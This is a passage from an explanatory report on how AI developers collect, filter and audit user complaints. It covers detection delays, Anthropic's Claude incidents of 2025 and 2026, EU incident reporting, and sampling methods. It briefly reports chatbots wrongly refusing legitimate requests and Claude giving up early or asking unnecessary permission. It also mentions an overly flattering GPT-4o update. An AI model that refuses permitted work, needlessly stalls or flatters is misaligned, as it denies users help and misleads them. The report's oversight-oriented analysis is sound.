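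Reviewers often disagree. Nie and colleagues had three people independently choose the more engaging response in each of a set of pairs. They trained one reward model only on unanimous choices and another on a randomly selected reviewer's choice for each pair. In a separate test, the first model agreed with unanimous judgements 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% before training. Developers may therefore not need to discard disputed examples.

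When the researchers tested the same models against single reviewers' choices, accuracy was about 59% before training and 59–60% afterwards, so noise almost hid the gain. A developer deciding whether a complaint is justified would be wise to ask several people. However, these reviewers were judging how engaging a response was, and they might agree more often about whether a sum is correct.

The developer should apply the same standard to praise as to complaints. Suppose it has received 60 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs, and ten of each are undeserved. Removing only the undeserved complaints raises measured approval from 60% to 67%, while removing both gives 62.5%. Complaints attract more scrutiny because addressing them means changing something, whereas nobody has a pressing reason to investigate a thumbs-up. The GPT-4o update and the ratings of disempowering conversations suggest that undeserved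 praise can be at least as harmful as undeserved complaints.

Some feedback is also dishonest. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, and people could coordinate their ratings to promote or damage a product. Signs of manipulation, such as many near-identical ratings from related accounts, can justify giving those ratings less weight even when nobody has checked every response. But a faulty update would likely cause a sudden burst of similar complaints too. A developer should test for the alleged fault before dismissing the complaints, even if they look coordinated, because people can also organize to complain about a real fault.

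### The danger of assuming that users are wrong

The main objection to discounting complaints is that developers benefit from judging them unjustified, since an unjustified complaint requires no repair and doesn't delay a release. Developers can also easily find a general reason to dismiss a complaint, because users do sometimes misunderstand a product, want something unsafe or dislike a correct answer.

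Many complaints about refusals can be right, but a developer that had read only about users' dislike of justified refusals might discard them all. Nie and colleagues found that early versions of their chatbot wrongly refused more than 20% of the time on prompts drawn from users' conversations. The rate fell below 5% in later versions, though not steadily, and on a set of internal conversations it rose above 30% in two of the middle versions. Nahar and colleagues cite a test of factual questions in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

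A blanket rule for discarding complaints is particularly risky because the share of justified complaints can change from one version to the next. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 requests a week, 950 of them for good reason, and one in ten of the refused users complains. Only five of the 100 complaints are justified, so discarding them all is right 95% of the time. Then an update adds 500 mistaken refusals a week. There are now 150 complaints, of which 55 are justified, but the developer still counts none. If reviewers checked each complaint, they would see the number of justified ones rise from five to 55, which would reveal the fault.

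Developers can also mistake a real fault for ordinary grumbling, as happened with some early complaints about Claude Code. A developer that discounts complaints on the grounds that users are wrong should be able to produce the specific responses they complained about and show what the users got wrong.

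## How do lost complaints delay the discovery of faults after release?

A widely used chatbot draws complaints every day, even when nothing new has gone wrong. A fault introduced by an update shows up as a rise above the usual number of complaints, and the developer has to decide when the rise is too large to be due to chance. Lost complaints delay that decision, and a short calculation gives the length of the delay.

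Suppose complaints average B a day and users complain independently of one another. Over t days the total averages Bt, and its standard deviation, the typical size of its random swings, is √(Bt). A fault that adds D complaints a day adds Dt to the total. If the developer investigates once the excess reaches z standard deviations, then Dt = z√(Bt), and the waiting time in days is

t = z²B / D².

Suppose a model normally receives 100 complaints a day and a fault adds 20 more each day. If the alert threshold is three standard deviations above normal, detecting the fault takes 9 × 100 / 20² = 2.25 days.

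| What the filters keep | Ordinary complaints per day | Complaints about the fault per day | Days to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 20 | 2.25 |
| A quarter of all complaints | 25 | 5 | 9 |
| A quarter of complaints about the fault, all others | 100 | 5 | 36 |
| All complaints about the fault, a quarter of the others | 25 | 20 | 0.56 |

Losing three quarters of all complaints makes a new fault take four times as long to detect. Losing three quarters of only the complaints about that fault makes it take sixteen times as long, because the signal shrinks while the ordinary complaints vary as much as before. This could easily happen, since a classifier trained on old complaints may not recognise the new ones and the feedback form may have no category for them. But a filter that removes only spam and complaints about known problems speeds up detection.

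The formula's estimates are optimistic in some ways. The developer has only about an even chance of noticing the fault within 2.25 days, and roughly an 80% chance within four. Complaints also come in bursts, after an outage or a popular post. If bursts double the typical daily swing from 10 complaints to 20, detection takes nine days even if no complaint gets lost.

The developer could lower the threshold to two standard deviations and expect to find the fault in one day. But a daily chart would then give a false alarm about every six weeks, compared with about every two years at three standard deviations. A company that watched 100 such charts would get about two false alarms a day.

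How quickly a developer finds a fault also depends on how it sorts complaints. If all 20 extra complaints come from one platform that normally produces 10 of the 100, a chart of that platform alone reveals the fault in about five hours. If the fault instead causes four different symptoms, each adding five complaints to its usual 25, a team that charts complaints by symptom needs nine days. Anthropic has described two episodes in which complaints were scattered this way.

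### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Some users complained in early August, but the company found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

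Complaint counts can be slow to reveal a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic hasn't published its counts, but suppose it usually receives 100 complaints a day and a fault affecting 16% of requests would add 20. If complaints rise in proportion to the requests affected, a fault affecting 0.8% would add one a day, and detecting it from the count alone would take 900 days.

Two more bugs followed in late August, and then a routine change made the misrouting much worse.

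| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | Misrouting begins, affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| August 25 | A faulty server setting begins to corrupt some responses from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| August 25 or 26 | New code for choosing words triggers a hidden compiler bug, later confirmed in Haiku 3.5 |
| August 29 | A change in how requests are spread across servers increases the misrouting, and complaints spike |
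| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the faulty server setting |
| September 4 | Anthropic corrects the routing and reverses the new code for Haiku 3.5 |
| September 12 | Anthropic reverses the new code for Opus 3 |
| September 16 | The routing fix has reached all of Anthropic's own platforms |

The complaints described different symptoms. Some people found Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, while others got code with obvious syntax errors. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their later requests were likely to go there too. As a result, users who had no trouble contradicted those with persistent trouble. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had persisted and become more frequent. Even then, it did not immediately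 connect the spike in reports on August 29 with a change made that day, which had looked routine.

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some responses by hand and tries the change on a small group of users. It says the evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding test that checks only whether the finished program works would count such a recovery as a full success, even though a user would have seen the mistake and waited for the model to correct it.

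The compiler bug was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. A user could have written an accurate report that nobody could confirm. A triage rule that closed any report that lacked reliable steps to reproduce the fault would have discarded good evidence.

Privacy controls slowed the investigation further. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. When users complained on a public forum but never pressed thumbs-down, Anthropic learned that something was wrong but didn't get a conversation to examine. Loosening the controls would weaken privacy for everyone who uses Claude. Anthropic said it would instead build tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy, and run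 quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public.

Users also found a part of the problem that Anthropic had overlooked. In a notice posted by September 9 and quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic described a bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as resolved. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that matched the compiler bug, which led to the change on September 12. According to an earlier notice Willison quoted, Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours before Anthropic reversed the update responsible. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text for several more days, so Anthropic may not have realised at first that the models shared a fault.

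### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The following spring, three changes made Claude Code worse while the underlying models stayed the same. The table summarises Anthropic's account of the changes.

| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | What users noticed | Why testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Tests showed only a slight loss |
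| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour, with a bug that kept deleting it | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | Other experiments hid the bug from staff |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers | April 16 | April 20 | Worse code | The tests run before release showed no loss |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting after users complained that at high effort it sometimes thought for so long that it appeared to have frozen. Soon afterwards, other users began saying that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users kept the default, and after more feedback the company restored the higher one. Much of the delay before it did so came after the complaints had arrived, while Anthropic was deciding how much weight to give them.

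The idle-session bug was harder to find. Claude Code keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after a long break, to reduce the cost of resuming. Instead, the program cleared it again on every later turn, so the model worked with less and less memory of why it had made its edits. Anthropic believes the bug also caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast, because the deletions stopped the system from reusing stored text. Someone sorting reports by topic could easily have filed those complaints under billing.

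The bug passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day, but an experiment running only on the company's internal servers made the bug hard to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Heavy use by employees could not make up for this, because those who never encountered the bug could not report it. It took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

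The company had tested the instruction to write less internally for several weeks, but it saw a 3% drop only during the investigation, on one of a broader set of evaluations. Small losses like this are hard to measure. If the drop was three percentage points on a test with a pass rate near 50%, the company would need about 2,200 runs with each version of the instructions for the difference to reach two standard deviations, though comparing the versions task by task would reduce that number.

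As in 2025, each change affected different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely with when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March and credits the eventual diagnosis to people who used the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. A count of complaints can show that something is wrong, but a few detailed reports may be more useful than hundreds of vague ones for identifying the fault.

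Both accounts show that weak or scattered complaints can delay a diagnosis by weeks even when they reach the developer. Losing any of those complaints would have made the delay longer. Neither account shows that anyone deleted complaints. Bots were closing many reports on Claude Code's tracker in early 2026, but Anthropic doesn't mention whether this slowed the diagnosis.

### An outside analysis of the logs

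Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted a detailed complaint on Claude Code's issue tracker in early April 2026, before Anthropic had explained the decline. Her team had noticed worse performance on complex work since February and had searched months of its own logs for the reason, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning.

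The main finding was that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. The average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times. The team also had a script to detect when Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. It found no cases before March 8 and then averaged about 10 a day, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*.

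Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the analysis probably misread part of the data. His reply appeared on the discussion site Hacker News, in a thread titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. Cherny explained that since February, a setting had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen and from saved transcripts. An analysis of those transcripts would find less reasoning even if the model was thinking as much as before. He accepted that two other changes had affected how long it thought. One, on February 9, let the model decide how much to reason. The other was the lower default effort, which he dated to March 3.

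Cherny's objection undermines the report's estimate that the depth of reasoning had fallen by about 67%, but not the count of files read before an edit, which doesn't depend on seeing the reasoning. The sudden rise in cases caught by the script also fits the change in default effort a few days earlier. But none of the three changes that Anthropic later described can explain a decline in February. The switch to self-chosen reasoning might explain it, or the team's work might have become harder. One participant in the thread suggested that running dozens of agents at once had left the team with code too tangled for any model to maintain. The analysis could show that Claude's behaviour had changed but not why, because it had logs from only one team and no comparison group.

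Claude had written the report, and another participant compared this to checking a broken calculator's answers with the same calculator. This is a fair criticism of the report's interpretations, but it matters less for the counts, which anyone with the logs could repeat.

Few other users could have done a similar analysis. A participant who said they had written the report pointed out that Claude Code deletes its local logs after 20 days by default. When the thread appeared on April 6, a user with that setting would have had no logs from before mid-March, and so no record of how the tool behaved before its default effort changed.

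Other outside measurements disagreed. Participants in the thread noted that an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance showed nothing unusual. If the tracker ran short tasks in fresh sessions, as benchmarks usually do, it could not have triggered the idle-session bug. By contrast, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code.

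The users might also have changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* raised the possibility of habituation, in which people grow used to a tool that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws. This was a reasonable suspicion, because voters on Chatbot Arena had become harsher towards models that hadn't changed. One Hacker News user found that they had sworn at Claude about twice as often in the past week as in the three weeks before, and wrote, "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has." The faults turned out to be real, though habituation may still have added to the complaints. To tell the two apart, a developer can check whether the complaints began suddenly and are limited to one model, since habituation should build up gradually and affect other models too.

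### The company's response

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Nolan writes that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic maintained that it had been open. Cherny had discussed the effort setting on X on March 6, and the company had announced the change in a pop-up and in its changelog. In both episodes Anthropic denied making its models worse on purpose, but in 2026 many users suspected it of doing so to save scarce computing power.

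About seven weeks passed between the change to the lower effort setting and the full explanation on April 23, according to LeadDev. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most want to hear that a company is investigating, even before it knows the cause.

Users who think a fault is their own are less likely to report it. One participant in the Hacker News thread had found Claude "extra 'dumb'" for two or three weeks and had blamed their own expectations or instructions. Another said that people on Reddit had mocked their complaints for days and told them they were using the tool wrongly. Besides being courteous, an early notice about a fault would probably encourage such users to report it. It would also lead some people to blame the fault for unrelated mistakes, so irrelevant complaints would increase along with relevant ones. Asking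 for specific examples, rather than just asking who has noticed a problem, would limit this.

### Incident databases and reports to regulators

A developer can miss its own faults for weeks, and outside records can currently reveal only a small class of these failures.

Public incident databases depend on somebody having already reported the failure publicly. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the EU wants its reporting rules to align with international efforts such as the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor draws on news coverage, which tends to arrive late. By the time Nolan's first article appeared on April 14, Anthropic had already restored the higher effort setting and fixed the idle-session bug. A database is more useful for finding patterns across companies than for warning one company about last week's update.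 There seem to be no good estimates of what share of AI incidents these databases capture.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents to regulators. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to report to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice accompanying its draft guidance on Article 73, gave August 2026 as the starting date for this duty.

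The EU amended the law in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as those covered by safety legislation. Article 73 is not in the postponed sections, but those sections determine which systems count as high-risk, so the duty will probably have little effect until they apply.

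The other duty, in Article 55, is already in force. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The July amendments also made it the sole supervisor of most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, which should include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The office will receive the serious-incident reports for these systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

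Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, the term "serious incident" covers death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to health, property or the environment, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. An ordinary loss of quality, such as a month of worse code, would not normally qualify, although the same kind of fault could if the code ran a hospital or a power grid.

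Even for graver events, it is unclear what the Act requires companies to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

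A legal duty to report incidents also can't cover those the provider never learns about. A regulator that relies on these reports therefore misses any complaints that never reached the provider or that the provider's filters removed.

### Voluntary reporting in drug safety

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, and researchers have measured how many side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for side effects intensively, for instance by monitoring hospital patients. They compared the number of side effects each study found with the number reported to official systems. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

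Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. In studies of general practice, a median of 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospital studies, the median for the more serious reactions was 95%, and in studies of particular drugs known to cause particular serious reactions, it was 85%. Rare, life-threatening conditions can go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. The national programme had received reports of only 4% of the 674 cases. The same review cites an Australian hospital that had reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions, so low reporting is not inevitable.

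These figures should make developers wary of treating a small number of complaints as a sign that little is wrong. But 94% is not an estimate for AI, and drug reporting differs from chatbot feedback in several ways. Much of the research on drugs concerns health professionals, who have to suspect that a drug caused a patient's symptoms and then find time to report it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A chatbot user reports their own experience and often needs only one click. But they may miss a wrong answer because it looks right, whereas a symptom such as a rash is visible.

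Drug researchers can check voluntary reports against studies that actively look for adverse reactions. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses in voluntary reports with the number in such a study. AI developers rarely publish an equivalent figure for dissatisfied users. Unlike doctors, though, they can run the same request through the old and new versions of a product and compare the results, subject to privacy rules on using real conversations.

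Time also matters more for AI than for medicines, because a medicine can stay the same for years while reports accumulate, but an AI product may change every week. If only 6% of complaints arrived, and every kind was equally likely to be lost, the fault that a developer could have found in 2.25 days would take 37.5 days to find, which is longer than any of the three changes to Claude Code lasted.

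## How can a developer find out that complaints are missing?

A developer can look for dissatisfied users directly, as the drug researchers did for side effects. It is easier to check whether its own filters are discarding complaints, because a filter receives each complaint before discarding it, while a silent user never submits one.

| Check | What the developer needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
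| Counts at every stage | A log of arrivals and removals | Where recorded feedback disappears |
| Test complaints | A tester who can trace each one | Losses before the first log entry |
| Audit sample | Copies of removed complaints | Valid complaints among the removals |
| Follow-up of silent users | A way to contact them | Opinions that users never expressed |
| Comparison of channels | Two or more lists of faults | Roughly how many faults nobody has reported |
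| Watch for sudden falls | Regular counts and a list of changes | New losses |

### Counts at every stage

At each stage, the amount of feedback received should equal the total passed on, removed, and still waiting. If the numbers don't add up, feedback is disappearing without a record. The developer should count praise and complaints separately, as in this invented week.

| Stage | Thumbs-ups remaining | Thumbs-downs remaining |
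|---|---|---|
| Pressed in the app | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Received by the server | 1,980 | 990 |
| After the privacy filter | 1,880 | 690 |
| After data cleaning | 1,790 | 480 |

The connection to the server loses 1% of thumbs-ups and 1% of thumbs-downs, which doesn't affect measured approval. The privacy filter removes 5% of the thumbs-ups but 30% of the thumbs-downs. Over the whole route, about 90% of thumbs-ups and 48% of thumbs-downs survive. A developer who counted all ratings together would have seen only that 76% survived.

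The developer also needs a reason for each removal, such as "contains a card number", to see which rule caused the loss. City of Dallas' *Audit of the Dallas Police Department's Complaint Process* (2019) shows what happens without one. The police computer system numbered incidents in sequence, and auditors found 471 unexplained gaps, representing at least 776 missing incidents. Department records showed that 531 had been deleted as mistaken entries, but nobody could account for the other 245. The missing incidents were not necessarily complaints, since the system also numbered commendations and vehicle pursuits. But officers had sometimes deleted entries before the Internal Affairs Division saw them, so nobody could check whether those entries were mistakes.

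Gaps in the numbering can't reveal a complaint that never received a number. Dallas station sergeants sometimes decided for themselves whether a complaint was valid, or tried to settle it on the spot without writing it down. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the same weakness in AI agents' activity logs. When 5% of the actions bypassed the program that assigned numbers, a 95% range calculated from gaps in the numbering almost never contained the true total.

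A developer should therefore start counting as early in the complaint process as it can, by recording button presses in the app and forms that users open but abandon. This still misses people who never find the form. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 generative AI products that asked for feedback, and a common problem was that the feedback tool was hard to find.

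### Test complaints

To find complaints that are lost before the first log entry, a tester can submit complaints through the channels users have and check whether each one arrives.

Auditors at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department test whether complaints get through by making calls themselves. For *Part I of Public Complaints Audit* (2025), they made eight anonymous calls to the complaints line, some in English and some in Spanish. Staff accepted five of the complaints. In two of the three failures, staff told a Spanish-speaking caller that no Spanish speaker was available, although they could have used a translation service. The auditors also made 16 calls to two police stations, where three callers, all speaking Spanish, did not reach a supervisor promptly.

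Eight calls give only a rough estimate. If staff accepted five, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Repeating the test helps. In three earlier audits by the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (2025), acceptance on the same line had fallen from 100% to 86% and then to 67%, so the later result was probably not due to chance alone.

The number of test complaints a developer needs to submit depends on how small a loss rate it wants to detect. If a filter drops one complaint in ten at random, a developer that submits 29 test complaints has a 95% chance of seeing at least one go missing. If the filter drops one in a hundred, the developer needs 299 for the same chance.

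A tester can also learn why a filter drops complaints by sending pairs that differ in only one respect. For example, the tester might report the missing hotel bill once politely and once with an insult, or once with an order number and once without. If only the polite version arrives, the insult probably triggered the filter. This method would have exposed the filter on Microsoft's Discord server only if the tester had thought of typing "Microslop". Testers would rely less on their own imagination if they borrowed the wording of real complaints from other websites.

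The tester should also check that the complaint arrives intact. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of Ethics Enforcement Section Tests* (2015) covers 52 tests in which undercover officers posed as members of the public with a complaint. In 11 of them, the caller's phone number was missing from the complaints system, so an investigator could not have called back. The software sometimes dropped the number if an officer saved it together with other details.

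Outsiders can run such tests too, but they see only the result. In a monitoring exercise on illegal hate speech in Slovakia, Facebook removed 6.1% of the content that testers reported and Instagram 12.1%, according to INACH's *DigiQ's Report on Notice and Action mechanism under Article 16*. Outsiders can't tell from removal rates alone whether a platform lost a report or read it and disagreed.

A developer should keep its list of test complaints where neither the filters nor the staff can access it. It should also remove the tests before it updates its charts or trains a model, because 20 tests a day could otherwise look like a new fault.

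### Audit samples

An audit sample is a random sample of removed feedback that a reviewer examines to see what the filter discards. Suppose a filter rejects 400 complaints in a month. The reviewer draws 20 at random and finds that 12 are valid. Then

estimated valid complaints lost = complaints rejected × share of the sample that is valid,

which is 400 × 60% = 240. With a sample this small, the 95% range runs from roughly 155 to 325. Reviewing 100 and finding 60 valid would narrow it to about 205 to 275.

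Even the low end of the first range is bad, so 20 reviews are enough to expose a very poor filter. But they are too few to show that a filter is good, because if none of the 20 had been valid, the 400 rejects could still have contained about 50 valid complaints.

Haque's three-model rule discarded an estimated total of about 180 relevant accessibility reports. If the 25 reports checked by hand were a random sample, the same arithmetic gives a 95% range of about 105 to 260.

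Lawyers use this method, called elusion testing, when one side in a lawsuit suspects the other of holding back documents. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a neck-worn cooling fan in which an order required the plaintiff to review a random sample of the documents it had set aside. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, written for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which reviewers find only three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, but the discard pile is so large that it probably contains between 60 and 810 of them. A filter that handles millions of ratings could likewise discard many valid complaints even if its error rate is very low.

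Checking only the rejected complaints can make a filter look better than it is, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns about document searches. Suppose the filter that lost 240 valid complaints kept 600 others. If all 600 are valid, it kept 71% of the valid complaints (600 of 840). If a sample of the kept complaints shows that only half are valid, it kept 56% (300 of 540). The developer should sample both the kept and the rejected complaints, and could later use the results to weight its training data.

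An audit sample is only as reliable as the reviewer's judgement, and it can't include messages that the system blocked without storing. It also provides no information about users who never complained.

### Asking silent users

To find out what silent users think, a developer can ask some of them. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz worked out in 1946 how to combine their answers with those of people who respond unprompted. In their design, a survey office mails out questionnaires, waits, and then sends interviewers to a random sample of the people who haven't replied. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, explain the method and its modern variants. Each volunteer counts once, while the people in the follow-up sample stand for everyone who stayed silent. For a chatbot,

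estimated satisfaction = (satisfied volunteers + silent users × satisfied share of the follow-up sample) / all users.

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, 16 users gave a thumbs-up, 20 gave a thumbs-down and 964 stayed silent. The raw ratings put satisfaction at 44%, though the truth is 80%, and collecting a million more ratings the same way would not correct the error. If the developer asks 100 randomly chosen silent users, and all of them answer and 81 say they were satisfied, the estimate becomes (16 + 964 × 0.81) / 1,000, or about 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 73% to 87%.

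This works only if everyone in the follow-up sample answers, which Neusy and colleagues call unrealistic today. Suppose 60 of the 100 answer and 49 of them are satisfied. The developer can assume that the other 40 would have answered in the same proportions, which again gives about 80%. But overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 49%, if all 40 were dissatisfied, to 87%, if all were satisfied. Sampling error widens this range further, but it is still much narrower than the range of 1.6% to 98% that the ratings alone allowed.

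A determined follow-up can get answers from most people who didn't reply the first time. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two American states that drew about 53,000 replies, at response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers then took a random sample of 1,300 people who hadn't replied, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90%.

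For a fixed budget, contacting a few people repeatedly usually works better than contacting many once. In simulations by Neusy and colleagues, the smallest follow-up sample that would use up the budget came close to minimizing the error. *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes a version of this in the Canadian Social Survey, which limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample in two rounds. The developer should also stop accepting volunteers' ratings before it draws the sample, because late ratings make it hard to combine the volunteers and the sample without bias.

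Following up with users measures their opinions, so a user who believed a wrong total will say that the answer was fine. It also misses people the developer can't contact, such as those who use a chatbot without an account. Developers can infer dissatisfaction from behaviour without asking anyone, but a follow-up sample is a good way to check those inferences.

### Comparing independent channels

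A developer that collects reports in two places can use the overlap to estimate how many faults it has not heard about. Ecologists developed this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose users report 200 distinct faults in the app and 150 on a forum, and 30 faults appear in both places. The app's list includes 30 of the forum's 150 faults, or 20%. If it includes the same share of all faults, there must be 200 / 0.2 of them. In general,

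estimated total = faults on list 1 × faults on list 2 / faults on both lists,

which gives 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000. The developer has seen 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 of these, so about 680 remain unreported. Chapman's formula, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to count cases of the disease, corrects a bias that arises in small samples. It gives a total of 978, with a 95% range of about 700 to 1,256.

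That range assumes that the lists are independent, which is doubtful for complaints. Someone who reports a fault in the app may well post about it on the forum too, and a conspicuous fault is more likely to appear on both lists than an obscure one. Suppose there are 1,500 faults. Independent lists of 200 and 150 would share about 20. If people who report in both places raise the overlap to 30, the estimate falls to 1,000, which is a third too low. But if users who get a helpful reply in the app then don't post on the forum, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

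Medical researchers have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the people who report the case to other registers. The review recommends using at least three sources, since with only two there is no way to tell whether they depend on each other. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* also used Chao's estimator, which gives a lower bound and relies less on the sources being independent. In the example it gives about 1,020 faults, hardly more than the standard formula, so a developer with 1,500 faults would still have underestimated the total.

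Theodoro's experiments on agent logs show how misleading estimates from related sources can be. Two of the logs passed through relay programs that the experiment repeatedly shut down at the same time. When Theodoro combined these logs with a record of the system's final state, the 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of the 277 runs that passed the integrity checks. With the two logs alone, the range contained the true number in only 10. In a separate simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so an analyst couldn't have detected the problem from the result. Complaints from an app and a forum could go missing together in a similar way if one classifier filtered both.

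The developer also has to recognize when two reports describe the same fault. If it misses 10 of the 30 matches in the example, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most don't ask in a standard way for details such as the model's version or how the reporter accessed it. Without those details, the developer has to guess which reports match.

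Longpre and colleagues also found that people who discover a flaw affecting several companies often have to report it to each one separately. Their tool lets reporters send a single report to several organizations. This should help flaws reach the people who can fix them. But copies of one report are not independent discoveries, so the organizations' lists would be useless for capture–recapture unless each record showed where the report came from.

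A developer with only one complaint channel can count the faults reported exactly once. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses this count to estimate how often users run into a fault that nobody has yet discovered. If 60 of 500 encounters involve faults seen only once, the estimate is 60 / 500, or 12%. On average, the estimate is slightly too high. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, it averaged 29.3%, compared with a true figure of 27.7%. But the method assumes a random sample of encounters, and complaints aren't one, because they leave out any fault that users don't notice.

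### Sudden falls in complaints

A fall in complaints may mean that the product has improved or that complaining has become harder. To tell which, the developer needs a dated list of changes to its forms, moderation rules and bots, as well as to the model.

Suppose a team receives an average of 700 complaints a week, with a typical random swing of about 26 (the square root of 700). A new required field on the complaint form then deters 15% of the users who would have complained, and complaints drop to 595. The drop is about four times the typical swing, so a weekly chart would show it at once. But if the model changed in the same week, the team could easily attribute the drop to the new model.

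When complaints fall after a developer changes the complaint form, the safest way to find out whether the form caused the drop is to keep the old form for a random half of users. Both halves use the same model, so if the old form still brings in 350 complaints a week and the new one only 298, the form is the likely cause. When a random split isn't possible, as with a moderation rule on a public forum, the developer can check whether other signs of trouble, such as refund requests, also fell.

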